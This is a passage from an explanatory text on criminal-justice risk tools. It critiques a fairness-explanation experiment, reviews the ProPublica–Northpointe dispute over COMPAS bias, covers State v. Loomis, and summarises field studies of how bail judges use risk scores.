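*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that appears to show that explanations can make people's own decisions fairer. The researchers recruited 48 Americans, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and did not require legal expertise. Participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles were based on the COMPAS data. The researchers added photographs to the profiles and assigned each criminal history to candidates of both races and sexes, so that no group had a worse record.

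Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order:

- **Alone.** They made 8 decisions from the profiles.
- **With AI.** They made 16 decisions, each with a recommendation to grant or deny parole.
- **With AI and a bias chart.** They made 32 decisions. Each recommendation came with a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias, showing its size, its direction and how much each feature contributed to it.

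The study did not use a real AI model. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that half were right and neither race did better, and they used a random-number generator to produce the charts presented as explanations, half of which showed high bias. Someone who saw a chart of bias against Black candidates and tried to compensate would therefore have been correcting a bias that the recommendations did not have, and it is hard to see why this should make decisions more equal.

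To measure unfairness, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference between the shares of Black and white candidates that each participant denied parole. They averaged the sizes of these differences, ignoring direction so that people with opposite biases wouldn't cancel each other out. The average racial gap was 27.1 points when participants worked alone, 18.8 with recommendations and 14.4 with charts. But ignoring direction also stops chance differences from cancelling out, and chance produces bigger gaps when there are fewer decisions.

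The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose that a participant ignores the profiles and flips a fair coin for each candidate. In the first condition there are four Black and four white candidates. The coin denies parole to equal numbers of each 27% of the time. It produces a gap of 25 points 44% of the time, 50 points 22% of the time, 75 points 6% of the time and 100 points 1% of the time. The average gap is 27.3 points, although a coin has no racial bias. For N decisions divided equally between two groups, the formula is:

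average gap = C(N, N/2) ÷ 2ᴺ

Here C(N, N/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the N decisions. For 8 decisions, the formula gives 70 ÷ 256, or 27.3%. For 16 it gives 12,870 ÷ 65,536, or 19.6%, and for 32 it gives 14.0%.

The same formula works for gaps in errors, but with half as many decisions, because half the candidates in each group had reoffended. The table compares the coin with the published averages, in percentage points.

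| Measure | Gap between | Alone (8) | With AI (16) | With chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates denied parole | Coin, any two groups | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| | Black and white | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| | Men and women | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Reoffenders granted parole | Coin, any two groups | 37.5 | 27.3 | 19.6 |
| | Black and white | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| | Men and women | 36.6 | 27.1 | 18.2 |
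| Non-reoffenders denied parole | Coin, any two groups | 37.5 | 27.3 | 19.6 |
| | Black and white | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| | Men and women | 29.2 | 22.9 | 12.9 |

The racial gap in parole denials is within one point of the gap that coin flips would produce in every condition. The match is looser for non-reoffenders, but the gaps shrink for them too. A significance test would not reveal the problem, because the result would usually be significant even if 48 people flipped coins. Their gap would fall by an average of 13.3 points from the first condition to the third, with a standard error of about 3.6.

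Participants were correct about 60% of the time, which is better than flipping coins. With the charts, the racial gap varied more from person to person than it would have with coin flips (a standard deviation of 16.3 points, compared with 10.8), so some participants may have treated Black and white candidates differently. But the number of decisions doubled at each step, so the design cannot show whether the charts reduced such differences, increased them or had no effect.

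Daish and colleagues did consider the unequal numbers. They report running a simulation on synthetic data before the study and finding "the variability introduced by the design of our study to be non-significant". They give no figures from the simulation, and the coin calculation is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

They also report that charts made parole denials more accurate. The share of denials that went to people who reoffended rose from 45.3% when participants worked alone to 62.8% with charts, although overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The 45.3% figure is suspiciously low, because if half of the candidates reoffended and 60% of decisions were right, at least 55% of all denials must have been right. An average of 45.3% per participant probably reflects small numbers again. For example, the researchers may have counted participants who denied nobody parole as having 0% correct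 denials.

In the third condition, each participant made 16 decisions with charts that showed high bias and 16 with charts that showed low bias. Comparing the two sets would be a better test because it would keep the number of decisions equal, but Daish and colleagues do not report this comparison. They report that participants correctly identified the size of the charted bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Participants agreed with the recommendations about as often with charts as without them, and found the version with charts harder to use.

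### When explanations expose bias

Explanations most reliably help people notice bias when the model uses a protected feature and the explanation lists it. Whoever writes the explanation can prevent this by leaving the feature out, as in the bail study. If the model uses a proxy, readers also need to know what the proxy stands for. If Daniel's county bought a model that used postcodes, it could publish the racial composition of each postcode, but an official would connect that information to the model only if the explanation listed postcodes.

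Figures on how the model treats each group can help readers who do not know about a particular proxy. In the loan experiment, people with explanations rated the college model as less fair after learning how many women and men it accepted, even if nobody had told them which colleges were linked to gender. Their own decisions also became more equal. In the survey by Nyarko and colleagues, hypothetical release figures also changed people's support for a tool.

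An official choosing a tool can use such figures to reject a model without knowing which ratings are wrong. But a judge cannot tell from a figure for all Black defendants whether race affected Daniel's rating. The judge could learn this from a faithful sensitivity explanation, which would state whether the rating would change if Daniel were white.

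## The dispute over what COMPAS bases its scores on

To find out whether a different race or address would have changed Daniel's rating, someone has to rerun the model with that input changed. Outsiders cannot do this with COMPAS because Northpointe has published only a partial formula for its recidivism scores and keeps the weights secret. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica approximated the scores with a regression and concluded that race affected them. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that the journalists may have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race, and that Northpointe's own formula described age wrongly. Neither group could check its account against the real calculation. Wisconsin's highest court could not see the calculation either, but it allowed judges to use the scores if a written warning came with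 them.

### ProPublica's figures for Broward County

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014, and kept the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial. The journalists matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They looked for new offences within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. Each defendant also had a score for failure to appear, which ProPublica did not analyse.

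The records covered a full two years for 7,214 people. ProPublica counted scores of 5 to 10, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk". The table gives ProPublica's results for general recidivism, with rearrest rates calculated from its counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
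| Rated low risk, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised racial differences in the scores' errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk rating.

### Northpointe's reply

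Northpointe published a 37-page critique, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company mainly argued that a rating meant about the same for everyone. Among people rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a judge had no reason to read the rating differently for the two groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show bias in COMPAS.

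Both sides' arithmetic was correct. In this invented example, a tool sorts two groups of 1,000 defendants, and each label means exactly the same thing in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests | 500 | 400 |
| Labelled high risk | 750, of whom 450 have a new arrest (60%) | 500, of whom 300 have a new arrest (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 250, of whom 50 have a new arrest (20%) | 500, of whom 100 have a new arrest (20%) |
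| False alarms, among people with no new arrest | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| Missed, among people with a new arrest | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

Group 1 has more new arrests, so the tool has to label more of its members high risk. Four in ten of those labels are wrong in either group, so group 1 gets more false alarms. It also has fewer people without a new arrest, so a larger share of them are wrongly labeled high risk. Suppose someone adjusted the tool to give group 2 the same error rates as group 1, so that it labeled 60% of people without a new arrest high risk and missed 10% of people with one. In group 2, it would label 360 people with a new arrest and 360 without one as high risk. The label would then be right 50% of the time in group 2 and 60% in group 1, so the tool would fail Northpointe's test.

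The conflict follows from a formula. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, v the share of high-risk labels that are right, and m the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool misses. Then:

false alarm rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different values of p, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false alarms. *Reevaluating COMPAS* describes the two standards as inconsistent in most realistic settings.

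ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that its analysis had allowed for different rearrest rates. One of its measures was the likelihood ratio, which is how much a higher-risk rating multiplies the odds of a new arrest. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that white defendants with a higher-risk rating were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with one, but its own table shows the opposite (59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants). The larger ratio for white defendants applied to lower starting odds.

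A judge needs a rating to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would never have reoffended cares more about the chance of being wrongly rated high risk. Both standards count arrests rather than crimes, so unequal policing could make a rating overstate how often Black defendants break the law. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) finds that pretrial datasets can contain numerous other measurement biases and errors.

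These rates don't show what the formula contains. Rudin and colleagues illustrated this with a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. In Broward County, the rule's false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its rate of missed reoffenders was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The COMPAS gaps were about twice as large. Black defendants in the data were younger; their median age at assessment was 27, compared with 33 for white defendants.

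### The regression that linked race to the scores

ProPublica based its argument about the formula itself on a logistic regression of 6,172 defendants. The regression estimated the chance of a higher-risk rating from race, gender, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher-risk rating for general recidivism and 77% more likely for violent recidivism. In its news story, ProPublica said the test had "isolated the effect of race".

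The 45% figure describes one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who is charged with a felony and does not reoffend. ProPublica's published coefficients give him a 17.9% chance of a higher-risk rating if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. For a man of Daniel's age with one prior offence and a misdemeanour charge, the coefficients give 44% and 55%, a relative difference of 27%. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had miscalculated and misinterpreted these ratios. The 45% is correct for the kind of defendant it describes, but it does not apply to Black defendants generally.

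Race is not one of the 137 questions in the COMPAS questionnaire, as ProPublica's *Machine Bias* acknowledges, so the race effect in the regression must have had another source. COMPAS might use inputs that correlate with race, such as education and employment, which ProPublica's data did not include. Or the regression might have modeled the permitted inputs poorly, so that the resulting error appeared as an effect of race.

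Northpointe called the regression misspecified. ProPublica replied that it had only tested whether race and scores were still related after adjusting for the other factors. The regression is a fair description of the sample, because Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with the same entries in ProPublica's data. But when it is used to judge whether anything racial in the formula caused this difference, the regression is a surrogate model, which imitates COMPAS using the features ProPublica had.

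### How age can pass for race

ProPublica's regression grouped age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it treated a man of 27 and a man of 33 as the same age. Rudin and colleagues estimate that in COMPAS, age alone gives the man of 27 a raw general recidivism score about 0.34 points higher.

In an imaginary county, the score depends only on age, every Black defendant is 27 and every white defendant is 33. A regression with ProPublica's age bands would show no effect of age, because everyone is in the same band. It would instead attribute 0.34 points to being Black and predict every score perfectly. This is the reverse of the proof by Lakkaraju and Bastani, because the regression is a surrogate with perfect fidelity that uses a prohibited feature the model does not use.

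The real defendants varied in age within each band, so the distortion would have been smaller, and the bands did capture part of the effect of age. Rudin and colleagues did not claim to know how much of the 45% was due to age. In an earlier version of their paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrongly wrote that ProPublica's regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, and they corrected this to three bands before publication.

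### Reconstructing the formula

The researchers began with Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, which prints an equation for the violent recidivism score. In slightly tidier notation, it is:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × past violence + w₄ × work and education + w₅ × past noncompliance

The guide withholds the values of the weights, which may all differ. The last three inputs are subscales, which COMPAS calculates from several questionnaire items. Read literally, the equation means that every extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this with ProPublica's data and probation records from the county clerk:

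1. They looked for people whose scores should reflect age alone. In the equation, only the two age terms lower the score, and everything else raises it. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to someone arrested for the first time, with no points on any subscale.
2. They plotted everyone's raw score against age and examined the lower edge of the cloud of points. If the equation were right, that edge would be a straight line.
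3. The edge was bent, so they fitted a series of straight segments to it, using about 100 people with no known record. Each extra year lowered the violent score by 0.205 points up to the age of about 22, but by only 0.026 points after 48. The general score followed a gentler curve.
4. They subtracted the age curve from every score and tried to predict the remainder with four statistical methods. Knowing a person's age barely improved the predictions, which suggested that they had removed the whole effect of age.
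5. They repeated the predictions with criminal records, with and without race. The records explained surprisingly little, and adding race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%.

They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account.

### What the reconstruction could not establish

Only Northpointe knows the formula, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. Their method also depends on finding people at nearly every age with no points on any subscale. They could check this for criminal history, but they had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on drug use. Few 18-year-olds have a steady job. If nearly all of them get points for lacking one, the lower edge would rise steeply at young ages even if the formula treated every year of age alike.

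Their test for race is weaker than it looks, because a small gain in accuracy can accompany a noticeable gap in scores between racial groups. In their linear model of the general score, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562. If race is simplified to two groups of equal size, that gain implies a gap of at least 2 × √(0.573² − 0.562²), or about 0.22 points, between people who are otherwise alike in the data. A four-year difference in age makes as much difference to the score of a defendant in his twenties. The missing items on work, education and drugs might explain the gap, but part of the dispute was whether those items are fair predictors or proxies for race.

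The researchers also pointed out that for every model of COMPAS that used race, they could find one without it that was almost as accurate. This undermines ProPublica's inference that COMPAS uses race, because a model can imitate COMPAS closely without using the same information. For the same reason, as the bail study's surrogates showed, an accurate imitation without race does not prove that COMPAS ignores race.

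### The reply from Equivant's staff

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza responded on the company's behalf. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as calling the printed equation "a clearly informal description" for practitioners. They wrote that explaining how the formula transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. They also described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed features.

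This comes close to conceding the argument about age. Jackson and Mendoza did not defend the straight line, and a lawyer who relied on the guide would have thought that a year of age counts as much at 50 as at 19. The guide is the maker's own explanation of the score, and it misled readers about the input that seems to matter most.

Other criticisms in the reply were valid. The paper had described COMPAS as based on up to 137 variables, but the violent score uses no more than 26 of them, as the researchers' table shows. Equivant had already raised this objection to another study in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*. Jackson and Mendoza also noted that the predictions "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age and could have stood in for it. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had found no separate effect of age at first arrest, but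 this does not fully answer the objection.

The most useful correction was that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the scores. They then thought cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses a person's record. Their earlier finding that criminal history mattered little was therefore partly due to their own data.

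The paper also lists people with long criminal records but the lowest violence scores, including one with 22 arrests and a prior charge of robbery with a deadly weapon. Rudin and colleagues suspected data-entry errors. But the formula may be meant to give low scores to older men with violent pasts, since the guide's hypothetical 51-year-old ranks only 3 despite five arrests for violent or weapons offences. An outsider cannot tell whether these low scores are errors or intended results.

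### Explanations that wrongly accuse

Most experiments on misleading explanations study explanations that make a model look better than it is, but an explanation can also lead readers to reject a model that deserves trust. ProPublica's regression would be an example if people who saw the real COMPAS formula found it acceptable, but nobody outside the company and its customers has been able to judge that.

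In the bail experiment, only 1 in 10 students trusted the model when its explanation mentioned race and gender. They would probably have distrusted it just as much if the explanation had mentioned race wrongly, since they had no way to check. An auditor therefore needs to test the model itself before approving it or reporting that it uses race, whatever a surrogate shows.

ProPublica could have made this mistake without meaning to deceive anyone, and it published its data and code, which let critics find the problem with age. Rudin and colleagues argue that the underlying fault was secrecy. If the formula had been public, the journalists could have read how it used age. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova disagreed in part, arguing that when bias comes from unrepresentative data, a simple model may not make it any easier to spot. Publishing the formula would have settled what COMPAS bases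 its scores on, but not whether those inputs are fair.

### State v. Loomis

Jackson and Mendoza stressed that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. The people being scored do not have this access. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had denied him parole. He could not change the outcome because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score.

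Eric Loomis brought the same problem before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in a sentencing case. Prosecutors had charged him in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, and the trial judge cited them as a sign of high risk. Loomis could see his answers and his scores, but not how COMPAS calculated the scores from the answers, because Northpointe considers the method a trade secret, as the court noted in a passage that *Layered Opacity* (2022) quotes.

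Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret calculation, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his gender into account. He believed that gender was a risk factor in the formula, while the state maintained that COMPAS used it only to choose the comparison group.

In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the inputs, since they came from public records and his own answers. The trial judge also had other information and was free to disregard the score. The court accepted that taking gender into account made predictions more accurate. ProPublica's data give some support to this: 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. The court held that using the score properly, and with the cautions it set out, "does not violate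 a defendant's right to due process", a line that Equivant quotes on its website. But a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

Rodríguez's experience is a strong objection to the first part of this reasoning, since correcting an input achieves little if nobody can show what difference it makes. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, found the second part ironic because the court relied on the judge's discretion, yet the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Rudin and colleagues add that a judge who wants to allow for something the tool missed, such as a new drug treatment programme, has to know how much weight the score already gives to everything else.

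The court required a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. It has five parts:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or determines scores.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
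- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring and updating.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff to use in treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Such a warning may not change much. In the bail experiment, every student read beforehand that the explanations were only correlational, yet 8 of the 9 who saw the most favourable explanation still trusted the model. The comparison is loose, because that caveat was about the explanation rather than the tool, and the readers were not judges. The experiment also had no unwarned group, so its results cannot show whether the caveat had some effect.

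In the loan experiment, people who had seen explanations treated women more equally after learning how many women and men the model accepted, so figures like these might work better. The Wisconsin warning about minority offenders contains no figures, and a judge who takes it seriously still has to guess how much to discount a Black defendant's score. ProPublica's error rates seem to support a discount, but Northpointe's figures do not, because Black defendants with a higher-risk rating in Broward County had new arrests slightly more often than white defendants with the same rating.

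## What judges do with risk scores in court

Wisconsin's warning can protect defendants only if judges would otherwise give the scores too much weight. Bail judges respond to risk scores but often disregard them. In two randomised trials, judges who saw a score agreed with its recommendation about six percentage points more often than judges who did not. None of the field studies described here varied the explanation that came with a score, so they cannot show whether a misleading explanation would change a judge's decision. They do give some idea of how much a bad score could matter in court.

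### Adopting a bad tool and following a bad score

A misleading explanation could put Daniel in jail in two ways. First, it could persuade the official who chooses the county's tool, as the list of rules without race persuaded 88% of the law students who read it. Daniel's judge, who might never read the explanation, would then receive a score from a tool that the county should have rejected. Second, the explanation could appear on the judge's own report, and a judge who might have doubted Daniel's score would follow the score because the reasons looked sound.

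The official's mistake harms defendants only through judges' decisions. A bad tool would do them no harm if judges ignored it completely, so the harm depends on how often a score changes what a judge does.

To measure how much a risk score influences judges, researchers have to compare decisions about similar defendants with and without a score, or with different recommendations. Measuring how often judges agree with the tool isn't enough, because they can agree with it without being influenced by it. A judge who never looks at the score may well expect a defendant with six missed hearings to miss another, and the tool may also give that defendant a high score.

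### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in only some cases (*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 2025). A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) treats the resulting allocation as essentially random. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

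*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see the PSA | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
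| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

Showing judges the PSA raised their agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 points. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, but judges required it of different defendants.

It is harder to establish whether the new decisions were better. In this analysis, cash bail is a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond, and nobody can observe that for a person who did not get one. Random allocation offers a way round the problem. Let q be the share of all defendants who would fail on a signature bond, by missing a hearing for example. It should be about the same in both groups. Let F be the share who received a signature bond and failed, and S the share who received one and succeeded. The judge's mistakes are the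 signature bonds that failed and the cash bail orders for people who would have succeeded:

error rate = F + (1 − q − S)

Nobody knows q, but it cancels out when researchers subtract the error rate without the PSA (group 0) from the error rate with it (group 1):

change in error rate = (F₁ − S₁) − (F₀ − S₀)

Suppose judges with the PSA give signature bonds to 75 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of those 75 fail. Judges without it give signature bonds to 73 of every 100, and 14 of those 73 fail. The two additional bonds add one failure and one success, so the error rate stays the same.

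Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges given the PSA made somewhat different decisions but showed no significant change in errors, whether the researchers counted missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. If the county had followed the PSA in every case, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing or argument from either side. They had the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and any criminal history they chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, they also had the PSA.

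The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool. When the PSA's recommendation was release, they required cash bail from about 80% of defendants if they didn't see the PSA and about 72% if they did. Judges' agreement with the PSA rose from 42% to 48% of all cases, about the same increase as in Dane County. But when the PSA did not recommend release, judges who saw it were no more likely to require cash bail. The tool seems to have made judges in Utah more lenient without making them harsher in other cases.

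In both trials, the same judges decided cases with and without the PSA. A judge who learned from the reports which factors predict missed hearings could have applied that knowledge in cases without a report, which would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses simulated judges to examine how such biases could alter the estimate from Dane County.

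### A new recommendation in Kentucky

Kentucky changed what judges heard about a risk score without changing how staff calculated it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a checklist that gave points for answers to yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge, who heard about the case and made a bail decision in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the number of points.

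In June 2011, a new state law made the risk level a required part of the call and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk."

The recommendation was far more lenient than existing practice. It covered 90% of cases, while judges had previously waived money bail in 32%. A cut-off that matched their earlier decisions would have recommended release only for defendants with fewer than 4 points, instead of fewer than 14. The right cut-off depends on how much risk a state will accept to keep people out of jail, which the points do not measure.

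Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% in the low- and moderate-risk group. Some of this rise could have come from the new duty to discuss the risk level, though Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself caused a rise of 30% to 40% among defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

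If recommendations only gave judges information, this one should have had little effect, because most judges already knew the risk level. Albright's results fit a different theory, in which a recommendation protects judges from blame. In slightly simplified form, a judge in this model sets money bail if:

P(failure) × C(failure) > P(detention) × C(detention)

Suppose a judge chooses between money bail and release without it by comparing the expected harm to their own reputation. Release harms it if the defendant misses court or is arrested again, and money bail harms it if the defendant stays in jail as a result. In an invented case, release has a 20% chance of causing a harm of 10, and money bail has a 50% chance of causing a harm of 3. The expected harm is 2 for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge could blame the state's recommendation for a bad outcome,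 the harm from a missed court date or new arrest might fall from 10 to 6. The expected harm of release would then be 1.2, and the judge would release the defendant without having changed their mind about the risk. A misleading explanation might also let the judge shift blame, although Albright did not test one.

Kentucky's judges fell far short of full compliance with risk-score recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that following every recommendation would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the actual rise was 4 points. The Intercept (2020), citing Stevenson's research, reports a larger effect, a 13-point increase in release without having to post bail. The two figures measure different outcomes, because the overall release rate also includes people who post money bail. By the beginning of 2016, more than half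 of the 13-point gain had disappeared.

The Intercept reports a 2019 finding by Albright that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black. Judges knew more about each case than the risk level, so this difference alone does not prove that race was the reason. But it shows that judges can treat defendants with the same risk level unequally, which even a perfectly accurate explanation of the tool would not reveal.

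### Are judges right to override the tool?

Officials often defend risk assessment tools by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on this argument in Loomis's case. The argument is strongest if judges depart from scores that are wrong.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city that has given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. They examined the version of the scoring tool used from 2016 to early 2020. Judges overrode about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

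A lenient judge will usually see more failures than a strict one because more people are free to fail. The study therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, it estimated how many failures there would have been among the 80 with the lowest scores. Judges' failure rates were on average 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than the tool's. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

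These results depend on estimating how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Similar defendants came before stricter or more lenient judges largely by chance, so the researchers extrapolated from the outcomes of people the more lenient judges released. Without that step, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere between 0% and 98%. The limits come from assuming the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

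The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference probably came from how they used information that the tool lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the worse judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

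The PSA did worse than the judges in the Dane County trial, which seems to point the other way, but that trial did not hold the release rate constant. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges imposed it on about 25%. Some of the tool's additional mistakes therefore came from a stricter local policy for converting scores into recommendations, not necessarily from worse predictions. The tools, courts and types of mistake also differed.

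Neither study tested judges on a tool built to hide something. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges could not improve on a fairly good tool, which leaves open whether they would notice a bad one. Still, the finding suggests that judicial discretion is a weak safeguard. If most overrides are no better than random, they would spare some of the people a bad tool wrongly labels risky, but only by chance.

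Public scrutiny does not appear to improve judges' decisions either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain as the vote approached. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and failure rates changed little. This fits Albright's theory, since releasing someone against a tool's advice is politically riskiest for a judge shortly before an election.

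### Cut-offs, case descriptions and interviews

A small difference in a score can have a large effect if it changes the label or recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues found that release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. In *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018), Cowgill compared Broward County defendants whose COMPAS scores were just below or just above a category threshold. Those just above it spent longer in jail. Such defendants are nearly identical on paper, so the label probably caused the difference. These comparisons cannot show how judges treat people whose scores are far from a cut-off.

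Judges may also interpret the same risk information differently for different defendants. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave judges a written description of a case. Adding risk information made the judges less likely to choose incarceration if the defendant was affluent but more likely if the defendant was poor. The task was sentencing, where judges may consider punishment as well as risk, and their decisions affected no real defendant. Still, the study used real judges and changed one thing at a time, which is seldom possible with court records.

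Interviews can help explain why the measured effects are so uneven. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to deal with competing institutional pressures. Scores can make a decision look more legitimate, but Esthappan warns that their measurement errors can also undermine that legitimacy. Albright cites ethnographic research by Christin and by Pruss as evidence of a "decoupling" between the expected and actual use of algorithms.

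A judge who uses a score strategically may cite it only when it supports the decision. Written reasons would then exaggerate the score's influence, since the judge might have made the same order without it. This makes it harder to infer influence from the finding that Cook County judges who gave case-specific reasons often mentioned risk scores. Misleading explanations could also supply wording for a decision that a judge has already made, a use that the experiments with students and crowdworkers did not examine.

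### What judges see beside the score

Judges in these studies received very different amounts of information.

| Court | Score | Recommendation | Reasons or other details | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011–2013 | Low, moderate or high | Release without money bail at low or moderate risk, from June 2011 | The officer's account of the case, but not the points | Whether there was a recommendation |
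| Dane County, 2017–2019 | Three PSA results | Signature bond or cash bail | The PSA's nine factors | Whether the judge received the PSA |
| Four Utah counties | Three PSA results | Release, bail and monitoring conditions | The nine factors and the events behind them, plus the case file | Whether the judge received the PSA |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Two scores from 1 to 6 | Release, release with check-ins, or detention | Every factor in the formula, plus race, gender, charges and housing | Which judge had the case, and which side of the cut-off the score was on |

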